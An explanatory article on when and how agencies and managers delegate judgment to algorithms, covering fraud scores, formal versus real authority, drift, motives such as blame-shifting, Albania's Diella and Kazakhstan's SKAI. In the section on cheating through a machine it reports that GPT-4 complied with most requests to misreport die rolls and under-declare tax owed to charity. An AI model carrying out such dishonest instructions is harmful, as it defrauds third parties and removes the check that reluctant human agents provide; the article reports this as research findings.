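# When and how decision-makers deliberately delegate judgment to algorithms

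## What it means to hand a judgment to an algorithm

Delegating judgment to an algorithm means letting a formula, a statistical model or an AI system make or shape a decision that a person or institution has the authority to make. Welfare agencies use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Judges in parts of the United States consult computed scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and some employers use software to rank job applications. The person or institution with the authority to decide is the decision-maker (economists and lawyers say "principal"), and the claimant, defendant or applicant is the decision subject. "Algorithm" is used loosely in this field to mean any automated procedure that produces a decision, a score or a recommendation, from a points table to a language model.

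Deciding whether an odd pattern of earnings justifies sending an investigator to a claimant's home requires judgment, because someone must weigh considerations that no rule fully settles in advance. Some automated tasks require no judgment, such as checking whether a claimant has reached pension age by subtracting the date of birth from today's date.

Suppose two benefit agencies buy software that scores claims for likely fraud from 0 to 100, and that they may well end up investigating exactly the same people. In the first, the director signs a resolution that sends every claim scoring above 80 to an investigator for the next twelve months. Caseworkers may pull a claim back out if they record a reason, and the director will review the arrangement at the end of the year or cancel it sooner. In the second, caseworkers were supposed to read each file and treat the score as one item among several.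 But the caseload grew, the score seemed right often enough, and after two years nobody reads the files.

The first agency has made a deliberate delegation, which is a conscious, bounded and revocable choice to let an algorithm make or shape a specified judgment. In the second, each caseworker practises deference, which means accepting the algorithm's output in place of one's own view in a given case. The second agency has also undergone drift, because the algorithm's authority grew without anyone deciding to extend it. Deference is compatible with deliberate delegation, and the first agency's caseworkers defer too, because their director told them to. Despite its signed resolution, the first agency will also start to drift if the twelve months run out and nobody holds the review, or if the housing office starts borrowing the score.

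*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on the design of computer systems, distinguishes who decides from who may change the decider. It defines a decider as anything that turns the information available at a decision point into a choice, so a caseworker, a fixed rule and a language model all qualify. A deliberate delegation is revocable because the person delegating hands over the decision but keeps the power to change the decider. The first director can raise the threshold or switch the score off on any working day. The second director formally has the same right, but caseworkers who have not read a file in two years would have to relearn the work before that right was of much use.

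Economists describe this gap as one between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, actual control over what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in 1997 and argued that whoever controls information and initiative gains real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their argument to AI decision support, where a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still formally approve the decisions. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that human review provides little assurance if it is reduced to "rapid endorsement of a machine-generated option". Machine advice can also improve poor decisions and reach people who have no access to a professional, so the paper argues that delegation should be judged against what would have happened without it.

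### Kinds of algorithm

What a decision-maker gives up depends partly on the type of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five classes. It separates two classes only where the technical difference changes what people can do, such as whether an auditor can inspect the logic or a citizen can contest the result, so an improvement in accuracy alone does not create a new class.

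The simplest class is the fixed formula, which the typology calls hand-coded. People write the rules and the software applies them. State benefit systems such as Florida's ACCESS and California's CalWIN work this way. Officials exercise all their judgment in advance, when they set the rules for every future case. People can read these rules, but the rules can still cause harm. Past failures of these systems typically came from wrongly coded rules, or from code that distorted the policy it was meant to carry out. A correctly coded rule can also have unintended effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave although it never mentions sex.

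With a statistical score, officials choose what to predict and which records to use, and the weights are calculated from those records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The typology calls this class "glass-box" because experts can read the weights and see which factors raise a score. A machine-learned classifier of the "black-box" class, such as a deep neural network, also learns from past cases, but even experts cannot follow its logic and have to test it by watching how it behaves. The typology's example is Amazon's abandoned résumé screener. Decision-makers accept the opacity because such models do better on images, free text and other messy data. The distinction is blurry in practice,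 since a regression with thousands of variables is also too complex for anyone to hold in mind.

An agency that delegates judgment to a language model usually relies on an outside technology company. The company trains the model on a general task, typically predicting the next word, and the agency then adapts it with instructions. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city had deployed it without enough testing on the law it was supposed to explain. A language model will also explain its answers fluently, but the explanation may not match how it produced them. Agents can also carry out a series of actions using other software. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, as an agent that can query public databases by itself. Because an agent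 is given a whole course of action, somebody has to watch it while it runs, and checking individual decisions afterwards is not enough.

In the typology, agents are a subset of general-purpose systems, which are a subset of black boxes, so both are opaque. Renting a model also weakens revocability. An agency can always stop using a language model, but it has limited control over how the model behaves, and a supplier's update can change the decider without the director deciding on the change.

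### Degrees of delegation

Algorithms that work the same way can be given different amounts of authority. An algorithm with the least authority only advises a caseworker, who sees a score and makes the decision. It may instead sort cases, sending some to an investigator and the rest to quick approval. With more authority, the algorithm decides unless an official overrides it by deciding differently. For example, payments stop automatically, but a caseworker can restart them. An algorithm with the most authority makes the final decision, and no official looks at the case before that decision takes effect.

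The score the first agency uses to sort claims is advisory for those above its threshold but practically final for those below it. The threshold, the score above which a case gets different treatment, is 80. An honest claimant who scores 85 is a false positive, a person the agency wrongly acts against, but an investigator will at least look at the file and may clear it. A fraudulent claim that scores 75 is a false negative, a wrongful failure to act, and nobody will see it, because the resolution allows caseworkers to take claims out of the investigators' pile but has no provision for adding them.

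*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes another scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the highest autonomy, observer. Its main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The paper measures autonomy by how far the designer intends an agent to act without its user, so a very capable model might only give advice, while a crude points table might make the final decision on someone's rent. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses no levels and treats delegation as a weight between 0 and 1 on the AI's recommendation.

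A full description of a delegation gives its kind as well as its degree. Rystrøm and colleagues object to classifications based only on the algorithm's role, because a system that "suggests" may return a single number or several paragraphs of persuasive prose, and an official will find one much easier to set aside than the other.

### Delegating and assigning a task

If the first agency had only asked a contractor to compute a score for each claim and file it away, it would have been assigning a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. It also requires clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and some means of establishing trust between the parties, so dividing up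 work and handing it out is not enough. Once investigators act on the score in the agency's name, someone has to decide how far the score's authority extends, who monitors it, and who is accountable when it goes wrong.

The paper lists features of a task that should determine how much control to keep when delegating it, including how serious a failure would be, how easily anyone can verify the result, and whether the effects can be undone. Undoing the effects is different from revoking the delegation. The director can cancel the scheme, but that will not reverse an eviction that followed a stopped payment the week before. Flagging a file for a second look is easy to undo, so the director can keep less control over it than over stopping payments.

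Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They warn that people who oversee AI develop such a zone towards its suggestions. This reverses the hierarchy in the second agency, where the caseworkers have formal authority over the score but treat its output as an order.

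Two features of the definition limit its use for public decisions. It describes delegation done well, but an agency that skips the boundaries and the trust-building has still delegated, only badly. It is also meant for networks of AI agents that hire one another under contract, where "transfer of accountability" has a fairly clear meaning. The meaning is much less clear for a fraud score, which nobody can dismiss or fine. For long chains of agents, the paper proposes stopping points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Only the second option is meaningful unless a company backs the agent financially. For a ministry or a court, the safer reading is probably that authority can move to the algorithm while accountability stays where it was.

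### Four principles from four cases

That reading is close to one of four principles that Frimpong (2025) proposes for leaders who use AI in high-stakes decisions. Frimpong's paper, *Algorithmic Authority and the Complexities of Delegated Decision-Making* (*International Journal of Organizational Leadership*), compares four well-known deployments: the algorithm behind the UK's A-level grades during the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon's hiring tool, the COMPAS reoffending score in American criminal justice, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

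The first principle, intentionality, requires leaders to choose consciously to involve AI rather than slide into automation by default. (Frimpong uses the word in its everyday sense, not the philosophical sense of the mind's capacity to be about something.) Interpretability is how far people can understand why an algorithm gives the outputs it gives, and the principle calls for explanations accessible enough to detect bias and justify a decision. Moral authorship requires people to claim ultimate responsibility explicitly, so that an identifiable person or institution owns the decision and its reasons and must answer for them. Justice calls for delegation structures that do not perpetuate existing inequities. More broadly, it concerns how errors, burdens and chances to object fall on different decision subjects.

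The first agency's resolution satisfies intentionality and, because someone signed it, partly satisfies moral authorship. It does not help meet the other two conditions. An agency can delegate a judgment with full intent and still send investigators mostly to single mothers who have no idea why they are being investigated.

Frimpong drew the principles from 61 public documents (government reports, internal memos and media articles) using grounded theory, in which a researcher builds categories from the texts instead of starting with a hypothesis. Two rounds of coding in NVivo, a program for tagging passages, produced a codebook of 32 items and 110 coded segments, and Frimpong reports substantial agreement between coders. Frimpong then used chi-square tests, which compare how often something occurs in different groups, to confirm that the themes applied consistently across the four cases.

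This supports the modest claim that similar concerns recur in the public record on four systems from different sectors and three countries. The recurrence is useful evidence because a checklist drawn from a single scandal might fit only that scandal. But the study has fewer than two coded segments per document and about three and a half per codebook item, so a test that finds no difference between cases is weak evidence that there is none. The choice of cases is a larger limitation, because all four are famous largely for the controversy they caused and the study includes no uncontroversial delegations for comparison. Successful agencies may neglect moral authorship just as often.

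Counting many more themes still could not show that following the principles improves decisions. That would require comparing agencies that follow them with similar agencies that do not, on errors, appeals or some other outcome. The principles are best treated as a list of questions to ask about a delegation, each supported by the arguments for it.

### A three-stage account of drift

Intentionality rules out automation by default but does not explain how an agency arrives at it. The preprint *Expectation Inflation of Artificial Intelligence* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes three stages. In rational delegation, people trust the system because of its performance and continue to oversee it. In normative drift, confidence exceeds the technical evidence, leaders begin to treat probabilities as certainties, and people stop discussing what the outputs mean. In moral substitution, people treat the AI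 as a fellow judge and leave ethical discretion to it.

Several feedback loops drive the move from one stage to the next. Each success leads people to believe the system can do more, and managers come to fear that using it too little will hurt their reputations. Staff who intervene less learn less about the cases, so their judgment becomes a poorer substitute for the system's. This last loop fits the second agency well. Public stories that present a working system as a fair one add to the pressure.

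The account is a conceptual proposal without data. Its central figure, a curve of human expectations rising past the system's capacity, plots no measurements, and Frimpong leaves building and validating measures to future research. One proposed measure is the share of decision cycles in which a human gives final validation. The second agency would score 100 per cent on it as long as the caseworkers still click "approve". Frimpong pairs this measure with a score for the depth of ethical reasoning. Telling considered judgment from routine approval would depend mostly on that score, which nobody has yet shown how to compute.

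Drift also probably doesn't require moral trust. The caseworkers in the second agency may think the score is stupid but follow it because they have sixty files to clear by five o'clock. Frimpong would then be wrong about the cause, and his audits of inflated expectations would find no problem while the score's authority kept growing. Interviewing staff at intervals after a system arrives could distinguish the two explanations.

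The preprint's main safeguard is a map that classes each process as automatable, shared or non-delegable, with a named steward to guard the boundaries. To make such a map, an agency would have to choose consciously what to delegate, which the second agency never did. The rule for drawing the map is harder to accept, because it would stop delegation wherever values conflict. Judgment consists largely of weighing conflicting considerations, so a strict reading would forbid almost any delegation of judgment, including the first director's carefully limited scheme.

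## Why decision-makers choose to delegate

Nobody at the second agency decided to delegate, so nobody there had a motive for it. The first director signed a resolution and presumably had at least one reason. The director may have expected the score to be more accurate, more consistent, or cheaper than the caseworkers. The director may also have wanted to stop caseworkers doing favours, to rule out exceptions in advance, or to have something to point to when an investigation went wrong. One resolution can serve all these purposes, so an outsider will struggle to tell which ones mattered.

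### Six motives

A decision-maker who delegates for accuracy expects the algorithm to make fewer or less serious mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide. The decision-maker can check this against past cases if the truth about them eventually became known.

Consistency is a separate reason to delegate. Two caseworkers can read the same file and disagree, and the same caseworker may be harsher on a Friday afternoon. A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same input. This often improves accuracy too, because the average squared error of estimates equals the square of their average error (the bias) plus their variance (the scatter). Suppose caseworkers estimate how much the agency has overpaid a claimant. Their estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of £300, so their average squared error is 90,000. A formula that is always £200 too high has an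 average squared error of only 40,000. By this measure it is more accurate than the caseworkers as well as more consistent, although it overbills every claimant by £200. Some algorithms are inconsistent, such as language models that can give different answers to the same question.

Volume and cost matter most when there are more files than staff can read, since the alternative to an algorithm may be a two-year queue. Suppose delegating saves an agency £12 a claim but leads to one extra wrongly stopped payment in every thousand claims. The agency gains as long as each of those mistakes costs less than £12,000. That will easily be true if it counts only its own costs, such as handling an appeal, but may not be if it also counts the harm to a claimant who cannot pay the rent.

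Delegation can also keep officials from using their discretion corruptly or with bias. If a formula ranks the bids for a road contract, bribing the official who opens them achieves nothing, because that official does not choose the winner. Albania's government gave this kind of reason for appointing an AI "minister" for public procurement. Some discretion still moves to the people who choose the criteria, enter the data and maintain the software. There are fewer of them, and they may be easier to audit, but one corrupt choice by them can affect every contract. People may also disagree about which officials are biased. Matthew DiGiuseppe of Leiden University hypothesises that in polarised societies people prefer politicians of their own party to AI, but become more willing to switch to AI when the other party is in power. If so, a change of government would also change which party's supporters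 favour the algorithm.

A decision-maker may instead want to bind their own future choices. The first director might foresee a minister phoning about a particular claimant and doubt that anyone will refuse. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that is best to announce in advance will not look best when the time comes to apply it. A published threshold helps because any exception is visible, but it doesn't bind a director very tightly if they can still revoke the whole scheme. The sensible compromise is probably to make the whole scheme easy to end but single exceptions hard to make, for instance by applying any change only to future claims.

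Unlike the other reasons to delegate, passing on blame doesn't require the algorithm to do anything well. The decision-maker only has to believe that other people will accept "the system flagged it" as an answer. Some philosophers call this use of technology agency laundering. Whether observers actually shift their blame is a separate question.

### What a decision-maker could say in public

One test of a motive for delegating is whether the decision-maker could announce it to the people subject to the decision. Passing blame to an algorithm fails this test, because a director who told claimants "I bought this score so that you couldn't blame me" would give them a reason to blame the director.

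The other motives are acceptable, but the decision-maker has to support each one. Anyone who claims accuracy needs to show error rates, and anyone who claims consistency needs evidence that the consistent answer is also tolerable. Anyone who claims to be removing corruption should be able to name the people who now control the criteria. Binding oneself is easy to defend as a way to avoid giving in to a minister's phone call, but much harder to defend when the real aim is to constrain an elected successor.

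Saving money is a legitimate reason for a public body to delegate, because it spends other people's money, but people accept this reason less readily once they hear about the risks. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment on using AI in welfare, taxation and bail decisions. Descriptions of the efficiency gains raised people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. Trust and perceived control both fell when the descriptions added that government might come to depend on the AI, or that people might be unable to assess or contest its decisions. An agency that defends a scheme on cost alone may therefore lose support when people ask how they can appeal.

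The test applies only to the reasons people give. A director who mostly wants protection from blame can still cite the algorithm's accuracy, and the figures may be right. Experiments can reveal more about people's actual reasons because researchers can change one incentive at a time.

### Aversion, appreciation and responsibility

Early research on people's willingness to use algorithms focused on their reluctance. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms, even ones that outperform humans, particularly after seeing them make a mistake. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people also disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the outcomes were good. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". People making numerical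 estimates and forecasts gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. So people's willingness depends heavily on the task and their role in it. Much of the moral research made people observers or gave them hypothetical dilemmas.

In the first study in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between two donations. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could intervene so that $7 would buy vitamin A for seven children instead. Framing this as a choice of which donation to destroy, as the researchers did in half the cases, made no significant difference. The researchers carried out the choices of one participant in ten. Half the participants could delegate to an AI and half to another participant, and anyone who delegated would never learn the outcome. Seventeen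 per cent of those offered the AI delegated, compared with 6.75 per cent of those offered a person.

Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 30 wrote that it would make a better decision and 13 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 1 wrote that the person would make a better decision and 12 that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Since about equal numbers wanted to hand over responsibility, belief in a better decision accounts for most of the difference in how many people chose each delegate. Those who expected the AI to decide better had little basis for this belief, because the researchers had told them nothing about the AI, which was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had decided for themselves.

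Hüholt and Szech suspected that the belief was convenient. Their second study, with 894 people in Germany and 3,949 in the United States, made the decision real for some participants and hypothetical for others. Overall, 27.8 per cent delegated to the AI and 18.3 per cent to a person. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9 to 29.7 per cent but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7 to 15.9 per cent. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, AI's ability to make moral decisions. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases.

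Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, earlier opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the pattern. It is consistent with people thinking better of a machine when it can relieve them of a burden. But the shift is less than a fifth of a point, and 2.81 is still below the middle of the scale. Real stakes may also have made people think harder about what an AI could do, which would not involve self-deception. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they delegated to the AI, but those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. About seven in ten people made the real decision themselves even when an AI was available.

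Managers seem less inclined to share blame with an algorithm than with a person. *Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2023) reports an incentivised experiment in which experienced managers forecast sales after receiving advice from a marketing expert or an AI. The experiment also varied whether the adviser was "blamable", which the paper says depends largely on whether the manager's superiors respect the adviser. Managers concentrated on accuracy unless they could share responsibility, in which case they concentrated on sharing it. They preferred to share it with a human unless they found the AI socially competent, which the experiment measured by how easy the AI was to interact with. If that result holds more widely, managers would rather share responsibility with a fluent language model than with a points table.

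*Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments with more than 400 managers. The managers had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates to recruit more effectively. They took more responsibility when the recommendation came from an algorithm than from the human resources department, but only when following it would break an ethical norm.

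Two differences from the Karlsruhe study may explain why these results look inconsistent with it. The human alternative here was a human resources department, which has the authority to make it useful for deflecting blame, unlike the random fellow participant in Karlsruhe. The managers also still had to decide after receiving advice, while the people in Karlsruhe could hand over the decision entirely. If so, an official who wants to avoid responsibility would do better to let the algorithm decide than to ask for its advice, and better still to turn to a respected colleague.

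The outcome probably matters as well. Earlier research found that people who follow algorithmic advice tend to claim more responsibility for successes and shift the blame for failures. Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *How Leaders' Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice*, used short descriptions of imagined decisions, called vignettes, to examine how this tendency is affected by a leader's moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to their view of themselves. Vignettes can show how responsible leaders think they would feel, but leaders may feel differently after reading about a real wrongful eviction in the newspaper. Still, the asymmetry suggests that the first director should put responsibility in writing before the results come in, which would leave less room to claim only the good ones.

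### Cheating through a machine

A decision-maker may also want the algorithm to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people privately saw a die roll and reported the number. For each of ten rolls, they earned the reported number in US cents, so they could earn more by lying.

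In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote rules that gave the number to report for each possible roll. Others chose training examples from an honest, a partly dishonest or a completely dishonest player. The rest set a goal on a seven-point dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 95 per cent of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75 per cent of those who wrote rules, 50 per cent of those who chose examples and 15 per cent of those who set goals. A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

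Köbis and colleagues propose that people find lying morally uncomfortable, but less so when they can ask for a profitable result without spelling out the lie. People can more easily pretend they are not asking for a lie when they turn a dial towards profit than when they write a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". The drop from 95 to 75 per cent under explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected, suggests that distance from the act of lying also matters.

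Deniability may not account for all of these differences, because the instructions differed in several ways at once. Some people may also have turned the dial at random. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the actual figure. Random choice cannot fully explain the results, though, because between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the maximum, and the results held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories.

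In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested whether a preview or moral labels would change how people set an algorithm on a scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", where higher settings meant more cheating. Some of the 788 participants could preview exactly what the algorithm would report at each setting. They tried more than seven settings on average, and the preview improved their predictions of what the algorithm would do, but it made no significant difference to the average setting, which was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without. For some participants, the ends of the scale read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", and these labels lowered the average from 4.80 to 3.56. The most common choice was the maximum with the neutral labels and complete honesty with the moral labels, although 20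 per cent of those who saw the moral labels still chose "maximize cheating".

This suggests that showing the first agency's director how the score works may not discourage them from choosing a self-serving setting. The director might choose differently if the control were labelled "maximise recoveries" rather than "accept more false accusations", even if it did the same thing under either label. But the bonuses were only £0.35 to £0.60, and a label may have less influence when a department's budget is at stake.

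Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, using the same interface for human and machine agents. In the die-roll game, they found no evidence that people requested more cheating from machines. In a tax game, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and a human agent 85.0 per cent. Humans and machines differed more in how often they complied. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent of requests for full cheating in the die-roll game and humans with 42 per cent, although the humans could earn a bonus by complying. In the tax game, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent.

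GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. Delegation is a concern whatever the exact rate, because a director who tells forty caseworkers to treat claimants unfairly risks some of them refusing, complaining or calling a journalist, while a fixed formula applies an unfair rule every time. The most effective safeguard in the experiments was a blunt ban on misreporting, added to the end of each person's instructions, but such a ban helps only if somebody has foreseen the particular kind of cheating.

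### What officials and managers would hand over

Officials and managers are choosy about what they would delegate. *AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment with public-sector managers and other staff, found that participants were generally sceptical about using AI for internal management and preferred it in a supporting role. Both groups were more hesitant about work that needs interpersonal skills. Managers were willing to introduce slightly more AI than staff were willing to accept, especially for technical work.

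*Delegating (or not) to machines* (Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, 2027) reports four studies with 2,507 participants, the first of them a survey of 206 American managers about collecting feedback from their staff. Business leaders were reluctant to let an AI assistant talk to employees for them, especially about sensitive subjects. They felt that a leader should show care, and that sending a machine would not. A comparison with a human assistant showed that this reluctance was specific to AI.

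König and Weissmueller (2025), in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*, found more openness among 300 German civil servants, who made 3,000 choices between hypothetical arrangements for dealing with the public. Whether the AI would serve clients well mattered most to them, ahead of efficiency gains and the organisation's norms. This is encouraging, but serving clients is also the answer civil servants would be happiest to give. Each option in a choice experiment combines several features, which makes it harder, though still possible, to give the respectable answer every time.

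Savings that come from cutting jobs may even put managers off adopting AI. In an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* found that evidence of AI's productivity benefits had no significant average effect on plans to adopt it. Evidence that AI displaces workers reduced intended adoption and advocacy by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect. A finance ministry may therefore want savings from job cuts that the manager who has to carry out its plan wants to avoid.

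### From small bets to public office

Most of this research on officials and managers concerns their own staff or their contact with the public, and very little concerns judgments like stopping a benefit. The cheating experiments used members of the public playing for small sums. Köbis and colleagues point out that the die-roll game predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging and deceptive selling. But a fare-dodger acts alone and for private gain, whereas an official works among colleagues, auditors and written rules, and usually gains something less direct, such as a met target or an uneventful year.

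Those surroundings could reduce dishonesty, because a resolution leaves a record that somebody may have to explain to a tribunal. They could also increase it. Everyone who cheats in the die game has seen the true number, but a director has no way to look up whether 80 is the right threshold for a fraud investigation, and so can lower it to meet a savings target and sincerely call this a matter of judgment. When a minister sets the target, a supplier builds the score and an official signs the contract, each can also blame someone else.

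Selecting better people might not solve the problem. In five experiments reported in *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. The experiments did not involve algorithms, but they give little support to the idea that office-holders are less prone to such temptations than the public.

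The finding most likely to carry over to government is that people ask for more dishonesty when they can state a goal and leave the method vague. The percentages probably won't carry over. Whether officials use AI to avoid blame is still largely untested. In *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) expect municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland to delegate more when a decision could have serious consequences and provoke a public backlash, but they were still collecting the data in April 2026. An agency could run a more direct test by telling a random half of its managers that an auditor will read the targets they set for an algorithm, then comparing their targets with those of the other managers.

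## Telling a real delegation from a nominal or accidental one

Announcements are poor evidence of intentionality, the first of Frimpong's four principles, because a government can announce a delegation it never makes, and an agency can delegate without saying so. An outsider has to find out separately whether the algorithm gained any authority and whether somebody chose to give it.

### Formal and real authority

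*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to help answer the first of these questions. A principal and an agent must choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the start. Both investigate, and the principal learns the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, although the principal always has the formal right to decide.

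An algorithm produces an output for every case, so e is effectively 1 and the algorithm's real authority is 1 − E. If a caseworker reads one file in twenty and approves the algorithm's output on the rest, the algorithm determines the outcome in nineteen of every twenty cases.

The model also gives the value of keeping the formal right to decide. Let B be the principal's benefit from the best decision, and α the chance that the agent's choice gives her that benefit. If neither side changes its effort, keeping the right is worth E × e × (1 − α) × B, because the right changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and disagree. Suppose a fraud score is correct on 90 per cent of claims. The right to overrule it is worth a tenth of B per claim to a caseworker who reads every file, and a two-hundredth of B to one who reads one file in twenty.

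Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegating the right to decide is that agents work harder to find good projects if they expect to get their way. This incentive doesn't apply to an algorithm, although it might motivate the algorithm's supplier. The case for delegating to algorithms has to rest on other grounds, such as accuracy or the cost of reading files.

An algorithm usually cannot hold an office, so "formal authority" here means, slightly more broadly, that an official rule gives the algorithm's output some effect. That produces four possibilities.

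| | The output settles what happens in practice | The output settles little in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **An official rule gives the output effect** | Both transferred: under the first agency's resolution, claims scoring below 80 escape investigation | Formal only: an AI has a vote on a board whose human members always agree with one another |
| **No official rule gives the output effect** | Real only: the second agency's caseworkers approve whatever the score suggests | Neither: a contractor computes a score and files it away |

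The table shows where authority lies, but not whether anyone intended to put it there. The second agency drifted into "real only". A director could create the same situation on purpose by quietly telling staff to follow the score while the written policy still required them to read the files.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's online services portal. By September, it had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents (Brussels Signal, 2025). That month Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister and promised that it would help to make public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption" (CP24, *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption*, 2025). Rama also said that the power to choose winning bidders would move "step-by-step" from ministries to AI. Taken at face value, this was a plan to transfer both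 formal and real authority.

The legal form was much more modest. The president approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. According to DW's *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?*, Article 2 of the decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. DW adds that Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, meaning a human being. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concluded two weeks after the announcement that the system was "not really part of the government". The decree did put a named person in charge of Diella, but making Rama responsible for the system does not give it any decisions to make, and the clause does not mention tenders.

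Prosecutors then accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, the kind of corruption Diella was supposed to prevent. In December 2025, Tirana Times reported that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest. By August 2026, prosecutors had brought charges but no indictments, and the investigation was continuing, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is no evidence that anyone has tampered with the system. It still matters for the plan, because the people who configure a system that evaluates bids have some of the real authority over who wins.

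The government's account of what Diella would do kept changing. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reported that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, apparently in 2027. On 10 November 2026, the public broadcaster RTSH's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi* reported that Rama was aiming for procurement done entirely with AI. A week later, Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. The government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, reported his message that technology would support every link in the process while decision-making "will remain human". Rama said in the same speech that the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

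So fourteen months after the announcement, the system meant to let Diella transform tenders did not exist. Diella belonged in the table's "neither" cell for the choice of winning bidders, despite its title.

Real authority may not stay with officials. Rama's plan has Diella supervise technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, and lets it draw on more than 40 public registers for information about each company. A specification can settle a tender before any bid arrives, for example by requiring an engine that only one manufacturer sells. If officials sign awards without examining the specification or the bids, E is close to zero and Diella has most of the real authority. The government could still keep its promise of human decisions in that case, because the promise covers formal authority.

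### SKAI, a vote on a sovereign fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, went further on paper. It holds $96 billion in assets, the government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. In *First in the Region*, published on 2 October 2025, the fund introduced SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights".

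SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. It analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other papers the fund has accumulated. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* adds that the fund uploaded all board documents from 2008 onward and that SKAI "was trained accordingly". That could mean the documents changed the model itself, or only that the model can look things up in them. If the model learned from the decisions, it will probably tend to recommend what earlier boards would have done. That would be an odd way to reform the fund, since *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Omirgazy, 2026) reports that President Tokayev criticised its boards as ineffective on 1 December 2026.

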